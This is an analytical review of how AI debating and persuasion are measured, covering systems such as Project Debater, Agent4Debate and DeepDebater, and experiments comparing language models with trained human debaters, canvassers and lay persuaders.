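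Unlike the detective stories, a motion about free buses has no correct answer, but researchers can still create debates in which they know something about how well each side argued. *DebateFlow*, by the developer shippy, has two models hold a four-turn debate and, in some debates, instructs one of them to argue badly in a particular way. That model might use weak evidence, leave gaps in its logic, fail to meet its burden of proof or drop an argument. If Anna argues that free buses save time because drivers no longer collect fares, and Ben has instructions to ignore that argument, a good judge should notice that he never answers it.

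Judges in *DebateFlow* name a winner and score each side on five qualities. They need the whole exchange to score two of these: whether arguments develop across turns instead of repeating the opening, and whether a speaker adapts to what the opponent did. So far the project offers a design and the tools to generate and annotate debates, but no results for judge models. A planted fault also doesn't reliably show which side should lose. The side with the fault can deserve to win, because the model may carry out its instructions badly or its opponent may make a worse mistake without being told to.

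A sound standard for judge models would probably need both planted faults and human judges. A judge model should change its verdict when someone removes a decisive rebuttal from the transcript, and keep it when someone only pads or rewords a speech. For debates without planted faults, the best available reference is several trained debaters who judge independently from a published manual. Using several shows how often they agree with each other, and a judge model that agrees with them about as often has done as well as can be expected.

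People would not need to read every debate. If trained human judges read a random 200 of the roughly 3,100 debates behind Mazur's June ratings and the judge models agreed with them on 80%, the margin of error would be about six points either way. But a random sample would include few debates between any two particular models, so to check the order at the top of the leaderboard, the human judges would need to read extra debates between the leaders, preferably ones in which the two models write very differently.

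## Rebuttal: models against trained human debaters

Judges decide the winner on the whole debate, so a model can win without rebutting well. Good rebuttal means finding the opponent's strongest point, answering it, and keeping one's own case consistent, and a fluent reply can fail at any of these.

Suppose Ben opens his case against free buses by arguing that the city needs the fare money to pay for evening services. Anna replies that buses would spend less time at stops if nobody had to pay, that tourists could get around more easily, and that people who can't afford the fare could take jobs across town. Her point about jobs is the strongest, because it describes a serious harm that fares cause now and that Ben's opening doesn't address.

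Ben might reply that tourists seldom choose a city for its bus fares. That is probably true, but it doesn't answer Anna's point about jobs. He might say instead that poverty has many causes and free buses won't end it. This seems to answer her, but Anna claimed only that people could get to work. Or he might argue that poor districts need twice as many buses more than they need free ones, because people can't commute if the buses don't come. That does answer Anna, but it undermines Ben's own case, because a city that can't afford to lose its fares can't afford to double its buses either. He would do better to propose free passes for people on low incomes, which would get the same people to work while other passengers' fares kept the evening buses running.

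A judge who read only the reply about doubling the buses would miss the contradiction, because seeing it requires comparing the reply with Ben's opening speech. Finding the strongest point also requires some understanding of how the opponent's argument fits together. The persuasive models in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* could not show that they recognised whether a claim had supporting premises.

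### Project Debater

IBM began work on Project Debater in 2012, aiming to have it debate a human champion live. The system took part in two debates before a smaller audience in June 2018 and made its official debut in San Francisco on 11 February 2019. There it argued for subsidising preschool against Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 world universities championship. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave two speeches of up to four minutes and a closing statement of up to two.

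The system described in *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) prepared for rebuttal by listing claims that the opponent might make. It drew these from about 400 million newspaper articles, a library of general arguments that people had written or edited, and, in a few cases, iDebate, a website with arguments for and against common motions. It then used speech recognition to transcribe the opponent's speech and checked which of the predicted claims had come up. It answered each match with a counter-argument from the library, a response from iDebate, or a newspaper sentence that seemed to oppose the claim. It could also respond to certain loaded words, such as "harmful", with a line that people had written in advance.

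This method depended on predicting the opponent's arguments. If the system had predicted Anna's claim that free buses reduce traffic, it might have replied with a newspaper report of a city where they had not. But it could not have worked out for itself, as Ben did, that the claim fails if the new passengers used to walk. The published design also has no step for deciding which of the opponent's points matters most.

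The system also had difficulty keeping its case consistent. One of its most common errors was mistaking which side an argument supported, which could lead it to argue for its opponent in its own speech. Across 78 test motions, rebuttals made up only 11.3% of the words it produced, while arguments from the newspapers and the library made up 69%.

The audience in San Francisco voted before and after the debate. Support for subsidies fell from 79% to 62% and opposition rose from 13% to 30%, so Natarajan won. But as Slonim and colleagues point out, he had 87% of the audience to win over, and Project Debater had only 21%. If two equally persuasive speakers had each won over a fifth of the people who weren't already on their side, support would have fallen to about 67% and opposition risen to about 28%, which is not far from the actual vote. The system's appearance at the Cambridge Union that November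 doesn't show how it compares with people, because, as Fortune (2019) reported, it assisted two human teams there instead of opposing one.

Slonim and colleagues also ran a larger evaluation on the 78 motions. For each motion, 20 crowd workers read an opening speech by Project Debater, an opposing speech by a human expert, and a second speech by Project Debater that was meant to include a rebuttal. The workers rated whether the system had given a "decent performance", and their average rating was at least 4 out of 5 on 50 of the motions. However, the expert had recorded the opposing speech in reply to another person rather than to Project Debater, and nobody answered the system's rebuttal. The workers also gave one rating for both of the system's speeches, so a good opening could have made up for a weak reply.

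In a separate comparison of opening speeches, the system scored slightly below expert human debaters. Noam Slonim, who conceived the project, called its results "somewhat inferior on average" in Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*.

### Agent4Debate

Modern language models can write a reply to any text, so they do not need to predict an opponent's claims. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a system built on this ability, Agent4Debate, which divides the work among four agents that run on the same model with different instructions. A Searcher looks up facts. An Analyzer reads the debate so far, works out where the two sides disagree and suggests lines of attack. A Writer drafts the speech, and a Reviewer sends it back for faults such as a rebuttal that contradicts the team's own case.

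Zhang and colleagues tested what each agent contributed by removing it and having the full system debate the reduced one 20 times. A judge model split three points between the two sides in each debate. The full system averaged 1.93 points against the version without a Reviewer and 2.12 against the version without a Searcher. The Reviewer seems to have helped, but on this judge's scores the Searcher, which supplied evidence, helped at least as much. It isn't clear how much of the Reviewer's contribution came from catching contradictions, since it also checked structure, evidence and style.

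The system then faced people in 30 debates in Chinese. The ten human debaters had each trained with a debate team for two to four years, and they had two days to prepare each motion. They gave their speeches aloud, with software transcribing them, and read the system's speeches as text. Three experienced debate judges gave the system an average of 1.78 points out of 3 and the humans 1.22. The judge model gave the system 2.58 and the humans 0.42.

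In a ranking of ten entrants, with all the human debaters pooled into one, the human judges placed the people fourth and the judge model placed them ninth. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the transcripts. The human speeches contained verbal tics and transcription errors, and people seldom cite their sources aloud, so the judge model gave them lower scores for language and sources. The human judges cared more about logic and rebuttal. In debates without people, the judge model had agreed with the human judges 66% of the time, compared with 74% agreement among the human judges themselves, so a judge model can evidently do reasonably well on debates between models and still score people unfairly.

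Even the human judges' scores don't settle whether the system debates better than trained humans. The system won about 59% of the points they awarded, but with only 30 debates, the margin of error could be as large as 18 percentage points either way.

### A 2024 model against 20 debaters

Belluzzo and colleagues ran a larger test in *This House Debates AI*, with one model facing 20 experienced human debaters across 100 debates of six turns each. Five raters per debate named a winner and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities. The researchers anonymised the debates, which was sensible because *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* found that people judge arguments more critically when they suspect that an AI is involved.

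The model won 51.2% of the time. This figure probably counts each rater's verdict separately, because it equals 256 wins out of 500 verdicts and doesn't match any whole number of wins out of 100 debates. Raters who read the same debate are likely to agree, so the 500 verdicts provide less information than 500 separate debates would. The margin of error is between four and ten points either way, so the model performed about as well as the people it faced.

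The model ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score, which seems better than winning half the time. Its lead in presentation may explain the difference, since it was only level with people on convincingness, evidence and originality. Strong presentation would raise its average over all 11 qualities, but a rater choosing a winner could ignore presentation. The exact rank is also uncertain, because 100 debates among 20 people is only five each, and a few unusually good or bad debates could move someone several places.

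The model matched the human debaters on convincingness over six turns, which suggests that its replies mostly held up. This is still indirect evidence about rebuttal, because a rater can find a speaker convincing without checking whether the speech answered the opponent's best point.

The model was Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in July 2024. It could already compete with experienced debaters in writing, and because current models are far more capable, the result is best read as a minimum for what they can do. Other evidence points to further gains. Raters scored prepared speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of human experts, and *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI persuaded people more effectively than championship debaters did. But neither result comes from a debate against a person, and nobody appears to have repeated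 the 100 debates with a current model.

A cheaper experiment would be to have current models debate Llama 3.1 405B. Llama was about level with the average human debater in this group, so if a current model beat it 80% of the time, a Bradley-Terry rating would predict a similar record against that average debater. The prediction could fail if people attack weaknesses that Llama's arguments don't expose, so researchers would need to check it with at least a few human opponents.

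### DeepDebater and its title

*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepDebater, a system for policy debate, which is a harder format. In policy debate, popular in American schools and colleges, one team proposes a specific plan and the other attacks it, over eight speeches with cross-examination. Debaters support their claims with "cards", which are quotations from published sources, each with a citation and a short summary of what it is meant to prove. DeepDebater draws on more than three million cards from past tournaments.

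Groups of agents running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, build each speech. They write search queries, choose evidence cards and draft an argument. A reviewing agent criticises each draft until it approves one or the system reaches a set number of attempts. For the opening speech, separate groups argue that a problem exists, that nobody is solving it and that the proposed plan would solve it. The other side's agents then look for harmful side effects of the plan, propose alternatives and attack the opening speech's evidence.

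For each later speech, the agents receive the whole transcript so far, and the system is meant to answer every argument in the previous speech. Cross-examination is simpler, with one agent asking questions and another answering. The system composes everything as text, and a synthetic voice then reads out the finished speeches, accompanied by an animated face.

The title calls the system "superpersuasive", which presumably means it can change people's minds better than skilled humans can, but none of the paper's three experiments measured whether anyone changed their mind.

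In one evaluation, five debate coaches rated three arguments by DeepDebater and three by people. They gave the system's arguments an average of 4.32 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.65 for the human-written ones. This is the paper's best evidence, because the coaches were experts and did not know who had written each argument. But the arguments were prepared cases for a plan, and no opponent had attacked them.

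In another experiment, DeepDebater won 17 of 20 simulated debates, according to a judge built on Google's Gemini model. The only human contribution to each debate was an opening speech written in advance, so no person answered the system's rebuttals. With so few debates, the true win rate could plausibly be between about 64% and 95%.

Roush and colleagues then had two more models judge the same 20 transcripts. Claude gave DeepDebater 80% of the wins and GPT-4.1 gave it 83%. Twenty verdicts can't yield 83% unless some were ties or GPT-4.1 judged transcripts more than once. This agreement is weak support, because judge models can share the same mistakes, and GPT-4.1 belongs to the same model family as the debater.

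Roush and colleagues are more cautious in their limitations section than in the paper's title. They acknowledge that what expert judges prefer may not persuade ordinary listeners, and they claim no statistical significance. They also report that the system occasionally overlooks an opponent's argument, which is a serious fault in debates where an unanswered argument can count as conceded. They have not thoroughly tested the system against opponents who try to exploit its weaknesses.

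DeepDebater's sample debate contains an obvious weakness. The system proposes a North American Union and claims that an article on organised crime "directly proves the necessity" of the plan. The article argues that fighting cross-border crime takes international cooperation, which countries can arrange without forming a union. A human opponent would probably point this out, and the system would then have to defend the link or retreat to a narrower claim, as Anna did with her buses. Because the experiments included no such opposition, they show that DeepDebater can prepare a strong case, but not that it can defend one against a person, let alone that it is superpersuasive.

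### Spoken matches in 2026

Several years after Project Debater's debut, nobody appears to have published measured results from a series of spoken debates between a current model and trained debaters, though there have been public demonstrations. At one in Beijing on 18 October 2026, two teams debated whether people still need to learn programming in the age of AI. Each team had two doctoral students from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two AI agents from one of the academy's institutes.

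Beijing Daily covered the debate in *北京怀柔科学城上演特殊辩论赛 4名博士生带“AI队友”打辩论* (2026). One side asked how people who can't program would spot logical errors in an AI's output. An AI on the other side replied that if an AI gives the wrong traffic information, anyone can check it against another map. According to Bu Dongbo, a co-chair of the conference that hosted the debate, the AI agents composed such replies on the spot. The reply is relevant and easy to follow, but it answers an easier question than the one asked, because a hidden fault in a program may have no check as simple as looking at a second map.

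The judges favoured the side against learning programming, the audience favoured the other side, and the debate ended in a draw. Both teams included AI agents and students, so even a clear win would not have shown how the two compared. Sun Yunhai, whom the organisers named best debater, found it hard to predict what an AI teammate would say next and thought people were still better at planning and developing tactics. That is one debater's impression, but an unpredictable teammate would make it harder for a team to keep its case consistent.

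On 25 November, the debater Meng Na faced an AI robot one-on-one in an exhibition match in Jiaxing, eastern China, over whether strict discipline or encouragement does more for young officials. 中华网's *人机交锋激荡青年思想火花 嘉兴市青年理论辩论赛决赛举行* (2026) praises the robot's logic and Meng's examples from working life, but names no winner and quotes none of the robot's arguments.

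## Persuasion: changing a listener's mind

Debates against trained speakers test whether a model can beat an opponent in front of judges. In a persuasion experiment, a model succeeds only if the listener's own opinion changes. A model could win a debate by arguing for free buses, but the same performance would fail in a persuasion experiment if the listener's opinion of free buses stayed the same.

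### How researchers measure persuasion

Suppose a group of people rate their agreement with free buses from 0 to 100, and the average is 40. Each of them then chats with Anna, and the average rises to 52. A second group also starts at 40, chats about gardening instead, and ends at 42. Anna's persuasive effect is the difference between the two final averages:

persuasive effect = average agreement after persuasion − average agreement after a neutral chat

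Here the effect is 10 percentage points. Without the gardening group, Anna would get credit for 12 points, two of which would have happened anyway.

An average like this doesn't show how the change is spread across people. Everyone might have moved by 10 points, or one person in five might have moved by 50 points while the rest didn't move. It also doesn't show how many people went from opposing free buses to supporting them.

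A clear advantage of the measure over a Bradley-Terry rating is that it has a meaningful zero. A persuader who scores zero does no better than small talk, and adding stronger persuaders to the experiment doesn't lower anyone's score. But the effect still depends on the issue and the listeners. A persuadee who already rates free buses at 95 can move up by only five points, however persuasive Anna is.

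### Conversation compared with a written message

A persuader can answer objections in a conversation, so conversation should work better than a static written message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this as part of three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Some participants read a 200-word message written by a model, while others had a conversation of two to ten turns with the model. Conversation moved people 2.94 points further than the message for GPT-4o and 3.60 points further for GPT-4.5.

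The paper gives these gains as 41% and 52%. Both are large, though the 41% for GPT-4o looks too low. The accepted manuscript of *The levers of political persuasion* puts the effect of GPT-4o's written message at 6.1 points, and the gain of 2.94 points is 48% of that.

The source of the gain is less clear. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, whereas most people can read 200 words in about a minute. People in the conversations could raise their own objections and get answers, but they also spent much longer on the subject and probably saw more arguments. The comparison shows that a conversation persuades better than a short message, but not how much of the difference is due to the replies.

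An earlier pair of experiments, reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found no advantage for conversation. GPT-4 argued against the views of about 3,700 Americans on immigration or on what schools should teach. Some people read a single generic message, and some read a message adapted to their background. Others had a six-turn conversation in which the model either argued its case or conducted a "motivational interview", drawing out people's own reasons to reconsider. Nearly all the approaches moved opinions, typically by 2.5 to 4 points, and conversation did no better than the generic message. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about two points, so they would probably have detected a gain as big as the one for GPT-4o.

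The two results may be compatible if conversation persuades mainly by delivering more material. A short conversation that makes the same argument as a message should then do about as well as the message, as it did in Argyle and colleagues' study. Their sessions lasted a few minutes at most, so the model had less time to add new arguments. When another model summarised the main argument each participant received, the summaries were much the same for messages and conversations. The motivational interviews, in which the model offered no new information, were often the least persuasive.

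Format may matter even when the facts stay the same. Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, gave people the same five facts about recycling or public transport in an essay, a chat or a text-based game. Of those who used the chatbot, 79% said afterwards that the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of those who read the essay. But each group had only 14 or 15 people, and the share who said they now intended to act was 29% in both the chat and essay groups. Participants also judged for themselves how much they had changed, and such judgements can be unreliable. People who played the game thought they had learned less than the essay readers did, but they scored higher in a quiz the next day.

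### Persuasiveness and general ability

A model's persuasiveness may not closely track its general ability. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, larger models tended to persuade better, with an effect about 1.6 points higher for every tenfold increase in training compute. But post-training, the adjustments developers make to a model after its initial training, could matter more. A March 2025 release of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 release, which was thought to be the same size. The newer release also beat GPT-4.5 (10.5 points) and Grok-3 (9.1), both thought to be considerably larger.

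The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Nothing suggests that it also became better at mathematics or programming, so a model's persuasive effect is weak evidence of its other abilities.

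### Earlier comparisons with lay people

The first comparisons between AI and human persuaders in conversation mostly used ordinary people recruited online. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), 900 participants had short debates with a person or with GPT-4, and some opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age and education. When GPT-4 had these details, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive.

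The study originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal details than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew this claim in an *Author Correction* after they found a calculation error. The corrected difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that personal information added only about 0.4 points, so any benefit is probably small.

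Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid the human persuaders for success. Participants earned money for correct answers on a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question, while a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them of one answer by live chat. They chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. These compliance rates include people who would have chosen that answer anyway, so they don't measure the persuasive effect itself. Claude's influence weakened over the course of the quiz, while the human persuaders' did not.

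The evidence was still mixed in 2025. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, including both of these, and found practically no overall difference between models and people (an average gap of 0.02 standard deviations). However, seven of the comparisons used single written messages, five of them from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the average is weak evidence about conversations with later models.

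### Models against expert persuaders

The largest test against skilled people is the one by Hackenburg and colleagues that included the elite debaters. It ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees. In the first three of its four studies, a model or a person argued for one of ten UK policy stances. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were told to focus on facts and evidence. Nobody told the persuadees whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

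The researchers tried to give the human persuaders a fair chance. They recruited five classes of persuader and offered prizes of £250 to £1,000 to the top four in most classes. The elite debaters, who included four world champions and 11 continental champions, voted to select the policy stances they expected to argue best. They had three weeks' notice, were paid for their research, and earned a bonus for each conversation based on how persuasive they were compared with AI.

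| Human persuaders | Number | Selection and preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Online workers with no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A median of about 10,000 career conversations; a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Roughly the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
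| Elite debaters | 56 | Semi-finalists or better at a major international competition; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | Returning debaters, after 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI beat every human class by a margin too large to be chance. The selected laypeople had no training in debate but had done well in four rounds of changing people's minds, and they came within about a point of the elite debaters. Years of winning debates seem to have helped only slightly more than demonstrated skill at persuasion.

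An average could hide a few people who are as good as the AI, so the researchers estimated each persuader's effect separately. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9 in the first two studies. This is partly because the method pulls each person's estimate towards the average for their class, since someone with only a handful of conversations can easily do well by luck. Without that adjustment, three people appeared to do better than the AI by a statistically significant margin. But if everyone were exactly as good as the AI, about 16 people would appear to do so by chance, so these three results are not evidence that anyone could beat it.

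AI's lead held on all ten issues, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points. It was larger among people who initially agreed less, who were also harder to persuade. The lead was 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of starting opinions and 3.7 points for someone three-quarters of the way up. People who already agreed had less room to move, which would shrink any gap between persuaders.

### Coaching the debaters

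In the second study, 43 of the elite debaters returned to learn from the AI that had beaten them. The coaching tool let them chat with the AI, read its instructions, and review their own earlier conversations, each marked with how much it had changed the persuadee's rating. They could also see what the AI would have said in their place at any point in a conversation. For most of them, this was the first feedback on how persuasive they were, because debaters in the first study never learned whether a persuadee's rating had changed.

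The debaters did change their approach. Their messages grew by about 19%, and they made 54% more fact-checkable claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance.

AI's lead over the debaters nevertheless fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. The 6.0 differs from the 4.6 in the table because it compares the debaters only with the AI in their own study, while the table uses AI's average over three studies. Since the debaters improved by only a point, about half of the narrowing seems to have come from AI doing slightly worse in the second study. The eight-hour course did not close the gap, but longer practice might do more, since eight hours is a short time to change habits built up over an average of nearly nine years of competition.

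### Donations, and opinions months later

People can agree with a statement without giving anything up, so the fourth study measured donations. Persuadees received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. On average, people who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more than people who had a neutral chat, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the neutral-chat group.

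Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts. It raised the share of people who gave anything by six percentage points more than the canvassers did, and its donors gave about 13 pence more each. The AI had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, which had worked in earlier research. The canvassers knew the cause well, but they worked by text chat, and the sum at stake was small.

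In September 2026, the researchers recontacted persuadees from all four studies. Of those from the first three studies, 2,782 rated the same policy stances again, most of them about ten months after their conversation.

| | Effect right after the conversation (points) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (points) | 95% interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

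About a seventh of AI's effect survived, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect, which left AI 1.5 points ahead. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, so much of the fading probably happens after the first month. When participants in the fourth study received another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI did not give a detectably larger share than those who had talked to the canvassers.

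Someone who has just spent a quarter of an hour chatting might raise their rating out of politeness, or because they have guessed what the researchers hope to see. Neither motive is likely to last ten months, so the 1.9 points that remained suggest that at least some of the change was real. But most of the 12.9-point change measured straight after the conversation did not last.

### Is throughput the explanation?

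Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's advantage to its speed. They argue that AI produces far more text than a person can in the same time, that the extra text contains more fact-checkable claims, and that these claims are what persuade listeners. Each step has some support, but the last is the least certain.

The AI produced text much faster than the elite debaters. Its replies came almost at once, and over six replies it wrote about 1,760 words, compared with about 320 for a debater. The chat platform widened the gap somewhat. Nobody could paste text, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply, so the debaters had to retype their prepared research in every conversation. But even if they could have pasted prepared paragraphs, they would have needed time to choose one that answered what the persuadee had just said.

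To find out whether the lead depended on throughput, the researchers slowed the AI down. In the second study, some persuadees talked to a version that matched the debaters' pace, waiting 92 seconds on average before replying and writing messages about as long as theirs. Models don't keep reliably to a word limit, so the researchers adjusted the limit each day to bring the overall average into line:

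new limit = (target − share of data collected × average length so far) / (share of data still to collect)

For example, suppose the target is 51 words and the messages average 57 words when half of the data has been collected. The new limit is (51 − 0.5 × 57) / 0.5, or 45 words, to make up for the earlier excess. In the end, the messages averaged 55 words.

The slowed AI lost 4.2 points of persuasive effect and tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. Persuadees were randomly assigned to the full-speed or slowed AI, so the limits almost certainly caused the loss. The AI's lead over these debaters therefore depended on writing more, writing faster, or both.

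The experiment can't separate those possibilities, because the researchers shortened and delayed the replies together. They compared long, instant replies only with short, slow ones. A shorter reply has room for fewer arguments. A longer wait could also make replies less persuasive, by letting the persuadee's attention wander or giving them time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to question what they read.

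Testing the two missing combinations would show whether length or delay mattered. If short, instant replies persuaded as well as long, instant ones, the delay would explain why short, slow replies did badly, and a word limit would not make a contest between a person and a model more even. If short, instant replies did as badly as short, slow ones, length would be the cause, and a word limit would be enough to make the contest even.

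The tie also makes the AI look formidable, because even without its main advantage it matched champion debaters who had chosen the issues, researched them for hours and studied its methods. Throughput may explain why the AI beat them, but tying with them still required considerable skill.

### Do the claims do the persuading?

Several lines of evidence suggest that claims matter. When the researchers slowed the AI, it made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Persuadees' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell about half as much.

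Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, whether or not the claims were accurate. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims in each conversation, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasive effect between AI and people.

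*The Levers of Political Persuasion* found a similar result when it compared eight sets of instructions, including ones that told the model to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values or begin by drawing out the listener's views. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model had no set strategy. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so this is stronger evidence than a simple correlation, but telling a model to use facts may change its tone and structure as well as its number of claims.

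The slowed AI made 12 claims per conversation but was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, who made roughly 4.6, and this does not fit the account well. The debaters' figure follows from their 54% increase, which amounted to about 1.6 claims and so implies a starting point of roughly 3. When AI roughly tripled its claims, from 12 to 37, its effect rose by 4.2 points. If persuasion depended only on the number of claims and followed the same curve for people, the slowed AI should have outperformed the coached debaters by about 3.6 points, well outside the margin of error. The claim counts are approximate, but rounding can't explain a gap that large.

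The debaters must therefore have made up for their missing claims in some other way. Much of a good argument contains no facts to look up. When Ben proposes free passes for people on low incomes instead of free buses for everyone, he makes no factual claim, but he gives a listener who worries about poor passengers a reason to change sides. Perhaps experienced debaters are better at finding such arguments, or at choosing the fact that a particular listener cares about. Neither explanation has been tested.

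Liu and colleagues had suggested that Claude persuaded quiz-takers by expressing more conviction than people did. Hackenburg and colleagues examined this explanation, among others, for AI's lead in conversations about policy. Their models used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for this did not reduce the models' lead. The findings may differ because the studies used different models and tasks. A confident tone could matter more when a listener has to guess the answer to a trivia question.

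People's choice of approach also does not explain why they lost to AI. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and AI led them by 6.0 points.

It is unclear why making more claims would persuade listeners. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener. The number of claims might also impress people who don't weigh them individually. Persuasiveness would then be weak evidence of good reasoning, and the bias would be similar to a judge's preference for long speeches.

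These possibilities would also lead to different results in a debate. If Anna tried to persuade a listener with 37 claims about free buses while Ben was there to answer, he could pick out the worst of them to cast doubt on the rest. That might work well if her case relied on the number of claims, but it would work less well if the listener found one claim decisive, unless Ben happened to choose that one.

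### How live the conversations were

The conversations were live, though "real-time" only in the loosest sense. Persuaders had to respond to whatever the persuadee wrote, and people were not allowed to paste text or type ahead, so they composed every message on the spot. This is more demanding than Project Debater's evaluation against recorded speeches.

The time pressure was mild, because either side could be inactive for up to four minutes before the conversation ended. The AI replied almost at once, though the rules didn't require it to, and the experiment didn't test whether it would argue worse under a tighter limit.

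All exchanges were also written and strictly turn-based, so a persuadee who spotted a mistake in the second sentence of a long reply could not interrupt to challenge it. By the time they could respond, the AI had finished its point and usually made several more, and the persuadee had to choose which to answer.

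## Whether persuasion in a text chat carries over to speech, action and daily life

In a phone call, a persuadee could interrupt at the first doubtful claim, and a persuader could talk no faster than people can listen. AI's lead over the elite debaters depended on its throughput, so it might lose much of that lead in speech. A persuadee who gives a higher rating after a chat also may not act on it, and might not have started the chat without being paid. A persuasion score is evidence of influence in general only if the effect also holds in speech, changes what people do, and occurs in conversations nobody is paid to start.

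### From text to speech

The most detailed measurements of spoken persuasion come from *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026). Before and after the experiment, 616 people in the UK rated feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). In between, three groups talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes and could interrupt it. With the first group, the model had instructions to maintain that feminism has not gone far enough; with the second, that it has gone too far; with the third, it had no assigned side. A control group only recorded a short statement of their own views.

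Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model took that side, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it took the other. Those shifts equal 9.6 and 3.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The larger shift is about the size of GPT-4o's effects in text chats about policy, even though nobody had told the model to persuade. The comparison is loose because the issues differed and the control group in the spoken experiment didn't talk to an AI.

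The group whose model had no assigned side also moved, by 3.7 points towards "not far enough". Frantzi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o leans that way by default and argues better when its instructions match. Their transcripts give this some support: with people who disagreed, the model engaged with their stated reasons in 83% of conversations when it argued "not far enough", but in only about a quarter when it argued "too far".

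But compared with the group where the model had no assigned side, assigning it one moved opinions by about 5.9 points in one direction and 7.5 in the other. The instructions may therefore have worked about equally well for both sides, in addition to a shift common to all conversations. That shift could come from the model's leaning, or from people giving a more socially approved answer after discussing feminism aloud.

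Whatever the cause, a test that used only one side of this issue would have given the same model a score of either 9.6 or 3.8, depending on the side. Debate benchmarks avoid this problem by swapping sides, and persuasion experiments could do the same. Asking the participants would not have revealed the difference, because they rated the model about equally persuasive on both sides.

The spoken conversations also contained far fewer words. The model and the participant together said about 1,310, whereas in the text experiments the AI alone wrote about 1,760 over six replies. Frantzi and colleagues had capped the model's replies at 125 tokens, or roughly 95 words. Most spoken conversations probably need some such limit, because few people would listen to a 90-second speech on the phone. If AI out-persuades people mainly by producing more text, its lead should shrink in speech, where a human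 debater can talk as fast as the model. This experiment couldn't test that because it had no human persuaders.

*The Sound of Persuasion* reports a much larger experiment that researchers at Brigham Young University ran by phone. AI agents called 4,300 people and tried to change their views on a political topic. Each agent was randomly assigned a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. Preece explains in *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI* that men and women tend to argue differently as well as sound different, so researchers can't easily tell whether listeners respond to the voice or the way of arguing. With the same prompt for every agent, the gender of the voice made no overall difference to persuasion, but female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes.

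The abstract gives no effect sizes. The experiment compared one voice with another, so it can't show whether a call persuades better than a chat, but it shows that a score for spoken persuasion measures the model and its voice together. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion in a field experiment with sales chatbots. Gentle and stern tones worked better than a coquettish one, and the gender of the voice mattered only in combination with its tone.

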